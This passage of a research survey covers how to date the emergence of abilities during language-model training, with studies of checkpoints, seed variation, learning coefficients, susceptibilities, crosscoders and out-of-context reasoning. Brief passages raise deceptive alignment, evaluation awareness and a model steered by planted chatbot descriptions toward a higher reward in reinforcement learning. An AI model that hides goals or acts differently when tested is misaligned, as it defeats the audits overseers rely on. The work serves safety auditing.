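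The best evidence for real jumps during training comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They tracked the probability that Pythia models assigned to the correct next token on single test items, such as completing a repeated string. It stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. This result alone would be weak evidence, because a probability can rise steeply even when the scores behind it rise steadily. They also inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had the ability into the checkpoint before it. This restored most of the missing performance, so the jump in the output coincided with a specific change inside the model.

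Descriptions of an onset as abrupt and as gradual can both be right about the same task. Baherwani and colleagues found that different items from one task jump at different times, so an average over hundreds of items can rise gradually even if each one changes abruptly.

### Variation between random seeds

The models in that experiment came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection made for studying chance in training. *PolyPythias* extended the Pythia family to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. The runs at each size differ only in their initial weights and in how the training text is shuffled into batches, and each has 154 checkpoints. Most runs develop similarly. Measures of linguistic knowledge start to leave their random baseline around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and settle near step 10,000. However, two of the ten 410M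 runs had sudden spikes in loss and ended with clearly worse scores. Someone with only one of those two runs would have had no evidence that it was unusual.

The onset of single abilities varies more. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same ability appeared at widely different steps across runs of the same size, and some of the smaller models never learned to complete the repeated string. All ten runs at 160M and at 410M did learn it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. By contrast, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed at nearly the same point in training across three seeds. One possible reason is that induction heads help with much ordinary text, while a particular test item depends on a narrower skill.

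Variation between runs also depends on the point in training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of five PolyPythias runs at each model size. The predictions grew less alike between steps 256 and 2,000, as the models began to use context, even though every run was getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest never did. An onset dated from a single run is therefore least reliable in the first few billion tokens, at least for models of these sizes.

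Averaging over seeds can also hide a split between runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, each with its last attention layer and output layer randomly reset. They trained each copy further on news text mixed with 10% questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The copies split into two groups, one with accuracy near 0% and one at 25% or above. The split remained when they switched to a continuous loss, so it wasn't an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. An average across the two groups would describe hardly any of the models. Reporting how many runs reach the threshold and how widely their onset dates vary is more informative.

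Researchers can rarely do this for safety-relevant properties. Olmo 3 has one public pretraining run at each size, so an onset measured from its checkpoints may be precise for that run but a poor guide to when the property would appear if the developers trained the model again.

### Prompt formats that early models cannot follow

The group of models near 0% in that experiment scored below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions because they failed to produce valid answers at all. Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden rises in MMLU scores to models learning the multiple-choice format. An onset on such a test may therefore mark when the model learned to answer with a letter, long after it learned the facts.

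The risk of mistaking unfamiliarity with a test's format for missing knowledge is high for questions about a model's own situation, which researchers usually ask as chat messages or multiple-choice items. Because Olmo 3's developers kept chat transcripts and question-answer pairs out of pretraining, a model could have the relevant knowledge for trillions of tokens and appear to gain it only in midtraining. Researchers can instead turn the question into a passage of ordinary text for the model to continue, and compare the probabilities of the possible endings. They can also include a control question in the same format about something the model certainly knows. If both scores rise together, the model has more likely learned the format than gained the knowledge.

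### Learning rates and gaps between checkpoints

The learning rate controls the size of each weight update, so it affects any measure of how much a model is changing. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it for the rest of training. van der Wal and colleagues trained linguistic probes on successive PolyPythias checkpoints and measured the angle between each probe and the next. The angle peaked around step 2,000, at the end of the warm-up, and then shrank until the end of training, roughly tracking the learning rate. A probe direction that barely moves late in training may have reached a stable form, or the updates may have become too small to move it. Comparing its movement with that of unrelated directions over the same checkpoints would help to separate these explanations. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the warm-up could also have distorted the early phases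 they describe.

Learning-rate decay can also affect when an ability appears to emerge. Smaller updates leave less noise in the weights, so scores may improve without the model learning anything new. Developers often lower the learning rate while switching to midtraining data, so a jump in scores at that point could come from either change. Training from the same checkpoint on the old data, with the same decay, would show how much of the jump is due to the new data.

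The rate also affects timing more directly. When Howe halved it in the small two-layer models, the gap between precursor and copying grew to 2.27 times its earlier length. Across 80 runs with various settings, the warning signal came fairly consistently at about 84% of the way to the onset, so a warning time measured in steps under one training recipe isn't a reliable guide to another.

Aoyama and colleagues' formula has no term for the learning rate, and it fits OLMo badly. With that model's batches of about 4 million tokens, it predicts that induction heads will form after little more than 1 billion tokens. They had left OLMo out because the heads would probably have formed before its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. But in Howe's tests, the first-generation model's copying advantage was only 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens and didn't pass 2 nats until 12 billion. Whatever the reason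 for the delay, it is safer to check the earliest checkpoint than to assume that the heads have already formed.

Wide gaps between checkpoints also hide whether a change was sudden or gradual. Researchers can retrain the stretch between two public checkpoints and save more often, as one group did for the first 100 steps of Olmo 3's SFT. When there are many checkpoints and testing them all is impractical, Baherwani and colleagues use binary search. They test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the onset and repeat, which takes about eight tests for 154 checkpoints. They report the midpoint of the final gap as the onset. The method works only if the ability doesn't disappear after it first appears, which they checked for their tasks.

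### Thresholds and the order in which skills appear

Some studies set the threshold as a fraction of the model's own best score, which seems fair to both weak and strong models. Howe set it at 50% of the maximum, but a single outlier late in one Pythia run spoiled the result. Howe then switched to fixed thresholds that the measure had to pass at two consecutive evaluations. For a probe, a fixed threshold also has to be higher than the probe's score on an untrained model, which can be well above chance.

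*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) shows how much this choice matters. In it, Liu, Sun and colleagues tested their implicit curriculum hypothesis, which is that different models learn skills in the same order. Their 91 tasks include copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word and doing two-step arithmetic. For each model, they tested about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the whole run if it was shorter. The models came from four families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia) and ranged from 410 million to 13 billion weights.

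With a fixed threshold of 80% accuracy, the average rank correlation between two models' orderings was 0.81 over 45 pairs. The lowest was 0.64, between OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 410M, and the highest was 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to strings and word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder tasks with several steps. Other ways of defining the onset gave these results over 36 pairs:

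| Definition of onset | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 |
| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds do badly because a weak model can reach half of its own low best score very early, without being able to do the task. The agreement under fixed thresholds is probably somewhat inflated, because tasks that a model never learns all rank last, and two models can therefore agree only because the same tasks are too hard for both.

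The study also tested whether skills build on each other. Some tasks combine two simpler ones, such as translating a word and then capitalising it. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either part. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in 3 it appeared before both. Because the checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, many skills must first appear at the same checkpoint, and a tie counts in favour of the hypothesis.

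Models also learned tasks at similar rates when they represented those tasks similarly. Liu and colleagues used the similarity between representations, along with the learning curves of the other tasks, to predict the learning curve of a held-out combined task, with an average *R*² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model.

The order in which properties appear carries over between model families better than the token counts at which they appear. It may therefore be more useful to report that a property appears after word translation and before two-step arithmetic than that it appears at 400 billion tokens. None of the 91 tasks concerns a model's knowledge of itself or its character, so nobody yet knows whether safety-relevant properties keep a stable place in this order.

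## Finding transitions without choosing a property in advance

Testing checkpoints for copying shows when copying begins, but it doesn't reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. In *developmental interpretability*, researchers look for points in training at which the model itself changes, using measures that don't depend on any particular ability, and then try to work out what changed. This is useful for safety because nobody has a complete list of the dangerous properties a model might acquire. If a method could identify the stretches of training in which something important happened, auditors would know which checkpoints to examine closely.

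Training loss is not sensitive enough to locate transitions, since it mostly just falls. Some researchers measure how complex the model's current solution is. Others compare successive checkpoints by their features or by the overall shape of their representations.

### Singular learning theory

The complexity measure comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded. In a neural network, different parameter settings can give the same predictions, because some weights can change with no effect and others can change together in ways that cancel out. Textbook statistics usually assumes that this doesn't happen. Singular learning theory measures how freely a solution's parameters can change in these ways.

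*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of two weights, *u* and *v*, that affect the loss only through their sum, so that the excess loss (the loss above its minimum) is (*u* + *v*)². The settings with an excess loss below some small *ε* form a strip, whose area is proportional to *ε*^½. If both weights mattered separately and the excess loss were *u*² + *v*², these settings would form a disc, whose area is proportional to *ε*.

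In general, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly as *ε*^*λ*, where the exponent *λ* is the learning coefficient. It is ½ for the strip and 1 for the disc. In a model with *d* weights that all matter separately, *λ* is *d*/2, and any freedom in the weights lowers it. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes *λ* as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half the remaining error. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) is the same quantity for the region around one solution, such as a checkpoint.

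The coefficient matters because of how an ideal Bayesian learner behaves. Such a learner starts with some probability on every setting of the weights and, as data come in, shifts it towards settings that predict well. After *n* samples, the probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−*F*), where *F* is its free energy:

*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

Here *L* is the solution's average loss per sample and the logarithm is natural. A lower *F* means a higher probability, so the first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity. Since *n* grows faster than log *n*, accuracy matters more as the amount of data increases.

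Suppose a simple solution has *λ* = 20 and a loss of 0.50, while a more complex one has *λ* = 60 and a loss of 0.49.

| Samples *n* | *F*, simple solution | *F*, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,184 | 5,453 |
| 42,600 | 21,513 | 21,514 |
| 100,000 | 50,230 | 49,691 |

The two solutions are equally probable when 0.01*n* = 40 log *n*, which happens near *n* = 42,600. Beyond that point the complex solution is more probable. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on *F*. About 500 samples before the crossing, the simple solution is about 90 times as probable as the complex one, and 500 samples after it, the odds are reversed. The formula leaves out smaller terms that would move the crossing a little.

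This is a phase transition in the strict sense, a switch between two distinct kinds of solution. Tracking the LLC across checkpoints can reveal such a transition even when it would be easy to miss on a training curve. In this example, the transition lowers the loss by only 0.01 but triples the LLC.

### Estimating the LLC of a checkpoint

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used an estimator from earlier work by Lau and colleagues:

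LLC ≈ *nβ* × (average loss of nearby settings − loss of the checkpoint)

A sampler finds nearby settings by starting from the checkpoint and taking many small steps like those of training, but with added random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. The number *β* controls how strongly the sampler is biased towards low loss. If much of the space around the checkpoint has equally low loss, the average loss barely rises and the estimate is low.

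The estimator assumes that the checkpoint sits at a local minimum of the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of training usually doesn't, and Ji and colleagues show that the estimate can be negative when nearby weights have lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training as long as the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough. In Pythia-1B, however, Ji and colleagues found no strength that worked well. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which was enough to change the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this made the estimate reflect only the pull. An LLC estimate for a larger model may therefore describe a region some distance from the model researchers meant to study.

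*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to gradient descent, which developers use to train models. A Bayesian learner weighs every parameter setting at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and could stay near a simple solution long after a more complex one had become more probable. The *n* in the formula also counts samples, whereas checkpoints differ in their number of training steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the link to ordinary training as conjectural, although experiments have confirmed the theory for Bayesian learning in small models. The best support Hoogland and colleagues cite for the link is a study of small autoencoders, in which Bayesian learning and gradient descent both jumped between ways of encoding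 the data and the estimated LLC jumped with them.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. They estimated its LLC throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, without referring to any ability. After setting the boundaries, they compared the stages with measures of the model's structure and behaviour.

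| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use token positions |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions improved with more context |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

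The boundaries fit the known development of induction heads well, and training runs with other random seeds gave similar boundaries. The heads that would later carry out induction had already begun to pass information to each other in stage 2, before either their attention patterns or the model's output showed any sign of induction.

The LLC fell during stage 3, whereas a transition raises it in the worked example. Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories of network development don't account for such simplification. Their evidence is also correlational. They interpreted the stages with measures designed for abilities they already knew about, so the blank in stage 5 could mean that nothing happened or that they lacked the right measure.

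Their other model, with about 50,000 weights, learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. Late in training, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A test using only typical inputs would have missed this, but the LLC fell markedly over the same period. This is the more interesting of the two results for safety because it links the LLC to a change in behaviour outside the usual range of inputs.

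It is less clear whether such measures work in larger models. Ji and colleagues used interventions to identify a circuit for matching closing brackets in Pythia-1B, made up of 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and others). They then measured the geometry of every component at all 154 checkpoints, staying close enough to each checkpoint's weights that the model's predictions hardly changed. Within that region, the LLC estimate depended almost entirely on how sharply the loss curved.

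Changes in a component's overall curvature tracked changes in how much the model depended on that component, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when the median component's history was used instead of the component's own. This measure therefore mostly reflected a trend across the whole model, which is little help in finding where something changed. Other measures were more specific to each component, including one based on scaling its output up or down slightly. The agreement between a component's estimated LLC and its importance at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

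### Susceptibilities

The LLC of a checkpoint is a single number, so it can't show which kinds of text a change concerns. *Susceptibilities* are more informative. The sampler varies the weights of one attention head while the rest of the model stays fixed. For each variation, researchers record how much the model's average loss rises, and how the loss on one particular token compares with that average. The susceptibility of the head to that token is

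*χ* = −Cov(rise in average loss, loss on this token − average loss)

If damaging the head worsens the model's prediction of this token more than its predictions of most others, *χ* is negative, which suggests the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests the head hinders that prediction. Mathematically, *χ* also describes how the head would respond if the training data contained slightly more examples of that token in that context.

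In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) applied this to the 3-million-weight model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. It has 16 attention heads, so every token in its context gets 16 susceptibilities. They mapped the tokens, placing those with similar susceptibilities close together, and compared maps from four points in training. At step 900, a single direction accounted for 98.8% of the variance in the susceptibilities. As induction heads formed, tokens that repeated an earlier sequence separated from the others.

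The maps also showed a group of spaces and line breaks splitting off from the main body. Wang and colleagues call it the "spacing fin" and connect it to a mechanism for counting spaces. Nobody had noticed this mechanism in earlier work on the same model, so the method had found something researchers weren't looking for. But Wang and colleagues recognised the fin on a map they had coloured by eight token categories chosen beforehand, including spacing. A change that cut across all eight categories would have been harder to see.

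Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, relied less on preset categories. They computed Pythia-14M's susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, and a clustering algorithm found 510 interpretable groups. Some were grammatical, such as the endings "'m" and "'ve", and others came from particular kinds of document, such as the brackets around multiple-choice options. About half matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M. The groups remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. They studied trained models rather than a series of checkpoints, so their results don't show when any group emerged, but the same analysis could in principle be run on earlier checkpoints to find out.

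Susceptibilities come from random variations around one checkpoint. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) contrasts this with observing how a network responds to further training. A prediction about the effect of more training data therefore needs to be tested by training on that data.

### Reweighting data to change what forms

Wang and Murfet ran that kind of check. If *dh* is a small change in the mix of training data and *dμ* is the resulting change in measures of the model's structure, susceptibilities give the approximate relation

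*dμ* = *χ* *dh*

The relation between data and structure can be inverted to find the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in structure. Wang and Murfet call this *patterning*. In the 3-million-parameter language model, they gave extra weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction heads, and the heads formed earlier. Giving those tokens less weight delayed the heads or prevented them from forming.

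In their other experiment, small models classified strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit every training example. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. The string "())(" passes the second rule but fails the first. Since both rules achieve zero loss, the free-energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will favour whichever has the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet calculated which examples would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other, changed the data accordingly and retrained. The share of models that learned each rule shifted as predicted.

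Wang and Murfet intervened on training, so their result is stronger evidence than a match between two curves. It also supports using Bayesian theory as a guide to gradient descent, which they call a hypothesis rather than a theorem. Deceptive alignment poses a similar problem, since two different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. In the bracket task, however, Wang and Murfet already knew both rules and could tell which one a model had learned.

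### One dictionary of features for many checkpoints

Separate sparse autoencoders for two checkpoints produce two unrelated lists of features. A *crosscoder* learns one list for a whole set of checkpoints. For each token, it reads the activations from every checkpoint and computes a single set of feature strengths *f*. It then reconstructs the activations of each checkpoint *c* using that checkpoint's own directions:

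activations at *c* ≈ *W*_c *f* + *b*_c

Training penalises the crosscoder for using many features or long directions, so if a feature is absent from a checkpoint, its direction there shrinks to almost nothing. Plotting the length of each feature's direction across checkpoints therefore shows when the feature appears, and researchers get these curves for tens of thousands of features at once.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features in the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B across 32 of the 154 checkpoints. Some features existed in the random initial weights and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Feature directions before and after that point were nearly at right angles, and the later directions rotated only gradually until the end of training. Some features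 appeared abruptly, while others built up slowly. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

The learning rate is still warming up at step 1,000, which may account for part of this reorganisation. The reorganisation cannot be dated more precisely from public checkpoints because there are none between steps 512 and 1,000.

In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Howe had found working induction heads in smaller Pythia models by step 1,000. Model size may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also measured different things. A head that copies any repeated token can exist long before the middle layer has separate features for particular kinds of repetition. Estimates of when induction appears can therefore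 differ by a factor of 10 or 100 within one model family.

In the other crosscoder study of pretraining, *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) examined when features start to matter for a task. They compared sets of two or three checkpoints of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form over a wrong one, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. In Pythia, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people had 2% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. Early features tended to detect fragments such as "-ans", and later ones detected grammatical classes. BLOOM began with separate features for different languages and later shared more features across languages.

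Pythia's accuracy on these verbs rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% by 4 billion and then stayed level. Its features kept changing long after that, so a flat score doesn't mean the model has stopped developing. But Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints partly by accuracy on the verb task, so this search did begin with a chosen property. They also used only three checkpoints, so their dates for the changes are very rough.

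Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched features across checkpoints if they responded to the same tokens. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training, and 73% of those in Pythia-160M and 59% of those in Pythia-410M were already present by step 1,000. Removing all 51 persistent features from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90 nats, while removing a similar number of equally broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57.

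The tokens that activated these features settled early, but the features' directions took much longer to settle. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the final directions in Pythia-160M with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features. A low cosine similarity between early and late directions is therefore weak evidence that a feature is new, because the same feature may have existed earlier in a different direction. For the same reason, a probe from the final model could fail on an early checkpoint that already has the feature.

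About a third of the persistent features were weakly active before training. Similarly, Ji and colleagues' linear probe for bracket nesting depth achieved an *R*² of 0.86 on the untrained Pythia-1B. Searches for new features, like probes, therefore need an untrained model as a baseline.

### Phases in the shape of representations

Another approach ignores individual features and measures how widely a model's activations spread. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, collected the final layer's activations for many texts and found the share *p*ᵢ of their variance along each principal direction. They summarised the spread as an effective rank:

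exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

If the variance is spread evenly over *k* directions, the effective rank is *k*. If it is split 90% to 10% between two directions, the effective rank is about 1.4.

In Pythia and OLMo models of up to 12 billion weights, pretraining went through the same sequence of phases:

- **Warm-up.** The effective rank falls quickly while the learning rate is rising, and the model produces repetitive text.
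- **Entropy-seeking.** The rank grows by a factor of two or three. The model's predictions come to match the frequencies of short phrases in its training text, and this match is closest near the end of the phase.
- **Compression-seeking.** The rank falls again as variance concentrates in the strongest directions. Accuracy on factual questions improves most in this phase.

The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so the effective rank shows changes that aren't visible in the loss. The phases may recur, since the 7B OLMo 2 model seemed to start another round of expansion and compression late in pretraining. When Li and colleagues followed an 8B model through post-training, SFT and DPO expanded the representations and RLVR compressed them.

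These phases are too coarse to date most individual properties. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 84% to 23%. When they instead removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%. The model's knowledge was spread over many weaker directions, each with little influence on the effective rank. So a new direction for evaluation awareness could appear without visibly changing the effective-rank curve.

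Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, borrow more directly from physics. For each layer, they measure how easily one document's activations can be told apart from other documents' and the number of directions in which they vary within the document. In eight trained models, both measures settled into the same small region as text passed through the layers. In most of 156 networks with random weights, they drifted away from it. During Pythia-1.4B's training, the layer-to-layer flow of these measures near that region changed from non-contracting to contracting, which Song and colleagues interpret as a phase transition. They drew the boundary between their phases empirically, from where trained and untrained networks ended up. It separates a working language model from a random network but would not separate two working models with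 different dispositions.

### Is a sharp change a phase transition?

Researchers use "phase transition" in several ways. Bayazit and colleagues use it for sudden jumps in accuracy or activation similarity, while *Math for AI safety* uses it for jumps in the estimated LLC. Critics of developmental interpretability object that a sharp curve is a phase transition only in the loose sense. To establish one in the strict sense, researchers would have to show that the model switched between two kinds of solution.

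A sharp curve can have a simpler explanation. Suppose an ability depends on two parts that are useless without each other, as previous-token heads and induction heads largely are for copying. Let *p* be the product of their strengths, with *p* = 1 when the ability is complete. If the parts start out equally weak and gradient descent minimises ½(1 − *p*)², then *p* follows

*dp*/*dt* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

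This is the equation for logistic growth, which gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from 0.01%, *p* takes 3.5 units of time to reach 10% and only another 2.2 to reach 90%. The rise is sudden because each part strengthens the other, and this explanation doesn't involve comparing the complexity of two solutions.

Proponents reply that the theory connects two kinds of transition. In a *dynamical* transition, gradient descent moves rapidly from the neighbourhood of one solution to that of another. In a *Bayesian* transition, the more probable solution changes as *n* grows. When training moves quickly to a solution with lower loss, researchers can estimate the LLC before and after the move. If the later solution has a higher LLC, the free-energy formula implies that the earlier, simpler solution was more probable up to some number of samples and the later one beyond it. A Bayesian transition then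 underlies the dynamical one. If the later solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, it is more probable at every *n*, so there is no Bayesian transition between the two.

That is a reasonable test, and the small autoencoders pass it. Stage 3 of the 3-million-weight language model would fail it because the LLC fell. For large models, the test depends on LLC estimates that may be unreliable, so strict phase transitions in their training remain unproven. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

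A loose transition is often enough to date a property, because a sharp rise in a good measure locates the change whatever caused it. For early warning, it matters more whether the property grows gradually or training switches between solutions. A sensitive test could find traces of a gradually growing property well before the sharp rise, but an audit shortly before a switch might find nothing.

### Safety-relevant properties in large models

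None of these studies has dated the onset of a safety-relevant property in a large model. The clearest stages come from a model with 3 million weights, and the patterning experiments used that model and small bracket classifiers. Ji and colleagues report that researchers have estimated LLCs or susceptibilities in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and in a 9-billion-weight reward model. But applying an estimator to a large model is much easier than showing what a change in the estimate means. The crosscoder studies covered general language features and verb agreement.

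The choice of model is part of the difficulty. Pythia has the most convenient checkpoints, but its training text dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, so it can contain little about how people test chatbots. A crosscoder for Olmo 3 would be a more promising place to look for features that respond to safety tests or to descriptions of AI systems, but it would take more compute. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing three checkpoints of a 1B model takes about 12 hours on one high-end GPU, and they expect difficulties beyond 7B when comparing many checkpoints.

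Small changes may be a harder problem. Learning to use context alters how a model predicts almost everything, and Hoogland and colleagues expect only changes on that scale to stand out in the LLC of a whole model. A model could begin to apply its knowledge of AI testing to itself with hardly any effect on its average loss. Researchers can make the LLC more sensitive by estimating it for one part of the network or on a narrower set of texts, such as transcripts of safety tests, but that again means choosing a property in advance.

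## Out-of-context reasoning at successive pretraining checkpoints

Berglund and colleagues tested out-of-context reasoning by fine-tuning base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including the German-speaking Pangolin, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. They then checked whether the models could answer questions as each chatbot would.

Berglund and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% without fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. The paraphrases are more realistic because real pretraining text also repeats facts in many different wordings. Adding worked examples from three other chatbots helped further, but GPT-3's score then ranged from 5% to 42% depending on the test prompt.

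Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does, but they were much worse at behaving that way themselves. The task was harder still when the models had to combine two facts because the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for instance by the company that made it. The best model scored 9% on these prompts.

In another experiment, facts learned this way changed what a model did in later reinforcement learning. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a 7B model for writing positive film reviews, but gave about ten times as much reward for any reply in German. After 500 updates, a model trained on data that included descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, while a model trained on the same data without those descriptions never found the larger reward.

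### Why the test requires fine-tuning

The test requires facts that are in the model's weights but not in its prompt. Invented facts suit this better than facts from pretraining, because a text collection of several trillion tokens may state the conclusion outright, and a right answer might then come from memory rather than reasoning. Planting the invented facts in the pretraining text would be the most direct method, but Berglund and colleagues judged a new pretraining run prohibitively expensive. They used fine-tuning instead and tested this substitute by mixing ordinary web text into the training data. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the mixture.

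To test a series of checkpoints, researchers copy each one, fine-tune every copy on the same invented facts and compare the answers. This shows when a latent capability appears, but a low score can be hard to interpret. The copy may not have learned the facts, which a direct question can check, or it may have learned them in a form that the rest of the network can't use. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) give an example of the second problem in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. Their model learned the facts equally well at two learning rates but drew much worse inferences from them at the higher rate. A fine-tuning recipe may also suit some checkpoints better than others, which could explain part of a change in score along the series.

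### Which components store and use a new fact

Feng and colleagues studied how a network combines a new fact with one it already knows. They taught OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, statements such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They then asked which language people speak in John Doe's city. To answer, the model has to get from John Doe to Tokyo, which is new, and from Tokyo to Japanese, which it learned in pretraining. Feng and colleagues call the components that make this possible *extractive structures* and divide them into three groups:

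- **Informative components** store the new fact as a change in their weights. Here they link John Doe to Tokyo.
- **Upstream components** process the prompt and query the stored fact. They represent the name "John Doe" in a form that the informative components respond to.
- **Downstream components** turn the retrieved fact into an answer. They get from Tokyo to Japanese.

To identify the groups, Feng and colleagues measured how swapping parts of the original and fine-tuned networks affected *R*, the log-probability of the right answer. For a component *C* with original weights *W*, fine-tuned weights *W*′ and all other weights unchanged, the informative score is

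*R*(*C* with *W*′) − *R*(*C* with *W*)

A high score means that the new weights in that one component are enough to make the answer more likely. The downstream score keeps the component's old weights but gives it the input it would receive from fine-tuned earlier layers. The upstream score measures how much more the component matters once the later layers have their new weights.

For the John Doe question, the informative components were mostly in the early and middle layers, at the words of the name, and the downstream components were in the late layers. The pattern changed when the new fact came second in the chain. In that version, the model learned who the mayor of Tokyo is and was asked to name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. It had already learned where the temple was, and late layers supplied the new fact about the mayor.

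To check this, Feng and colleagues kept some layers fixed during fine-tuning. They scored the model by the right answer's rank among about 20 options, where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages about 9.5.

| Layers kept fixed | Mean rank, new fact first | Mean rank, new fact second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

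With either set of layers fixed, the model still recalled the new facts perfectly when asked directly, but its ability to draw conclusions from a fact depended on where in the network the fact was stored. A checkpoint that recalls everything it was taught may therefore still fail a test of out-of-context reasoning.

### How pretraining could create these structures

Feng and colleagues propose that extractive structures form when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Suppose a model has learned that a person lives in Tokyo and is later trained on a sentence saying that people in that person's city speak Japanese. It can memorise the second sentence separately, or it can learn to retrieve the city and work out the language. Either solution lowers the training loss, but only the second also works for other people and cities.

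This explanation predicts that the order of the data matters. If every consequence comes before the fact behind it, the model has nothing to retrieve and can only memorise. To test this, Feng and colleagues invented two relations, one linking people to cities and the other linking the same people to an animal assigned to their city. They trained copies of the model on both relations for 80 people, in different orders, then taught each copy the cities of 20 new people and asked about their animals. All the copies learned the original 80 people equally well. The copies that saw the facts first, or facts and consequences mixed together, generalised to the new people far better than the copy that saw the consequences first. That copy still did slightly better than chance, so some other mechanism must also contribute.

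A second experiment tested whether the learned method was separate from the particular facts. Feng and colleagues trained a model on the cities and then on the animals. They added the weight change from the second step to another copy of the model, which had learned a reshuffled list of who lives where. If the change contained a general method for getting from a person's city to its animal, the second copy should give animals that fit its own list. The mean rank of those animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, they added the weight change from a model trained on the animals alone, and the mean rank was 8.38. The first transfer also carried over some of the original person-animal pairs, so the first model had partly memorised them.

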